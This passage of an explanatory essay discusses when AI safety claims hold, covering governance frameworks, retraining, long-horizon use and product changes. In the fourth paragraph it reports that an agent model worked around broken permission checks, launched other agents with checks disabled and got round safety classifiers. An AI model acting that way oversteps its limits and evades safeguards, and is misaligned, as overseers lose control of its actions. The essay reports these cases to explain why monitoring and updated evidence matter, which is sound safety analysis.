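Legal compliance concerns procedures more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks for models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's equivalent documents its "technical and organizational protocols". If an auditor compares a developer's conduct with such a document, the result describes the developer. A favourable result may be evidence that the model is safe, as a good engineering record is, but it doesn't rule out any particular action by the model.

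### When does a safety claim expire?

A safety claim about one version of a system may not apply to the next, so the developer needs evidence about the new version. Further training can make a model better or worse. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor.

Longer use can have a similar effect. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A backup agent that passes 10,000 ten-minute tasks might likewise behave differently on the third day of a single task.

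The product around a model can change even when the model doesn't. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added to its system card an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that Astra powers. A result from short conversations wouldn't automatically apply to an agent that runs continuously and may have other tools.

An agent may weaken a permission check. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and saw no sign that it had an independent goal. These cases and those of working around safety classifiers together made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but one task can involve many completions, so the share of tasks affected could be higher.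 A claim based on a permission therefore also needs evidence that the agent can't switch off the check.

Some rules now require developers to revisit their safety claims. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second requirement probably matters more, since Anthropic alone published system cards for three releases between July 24 and September 22.
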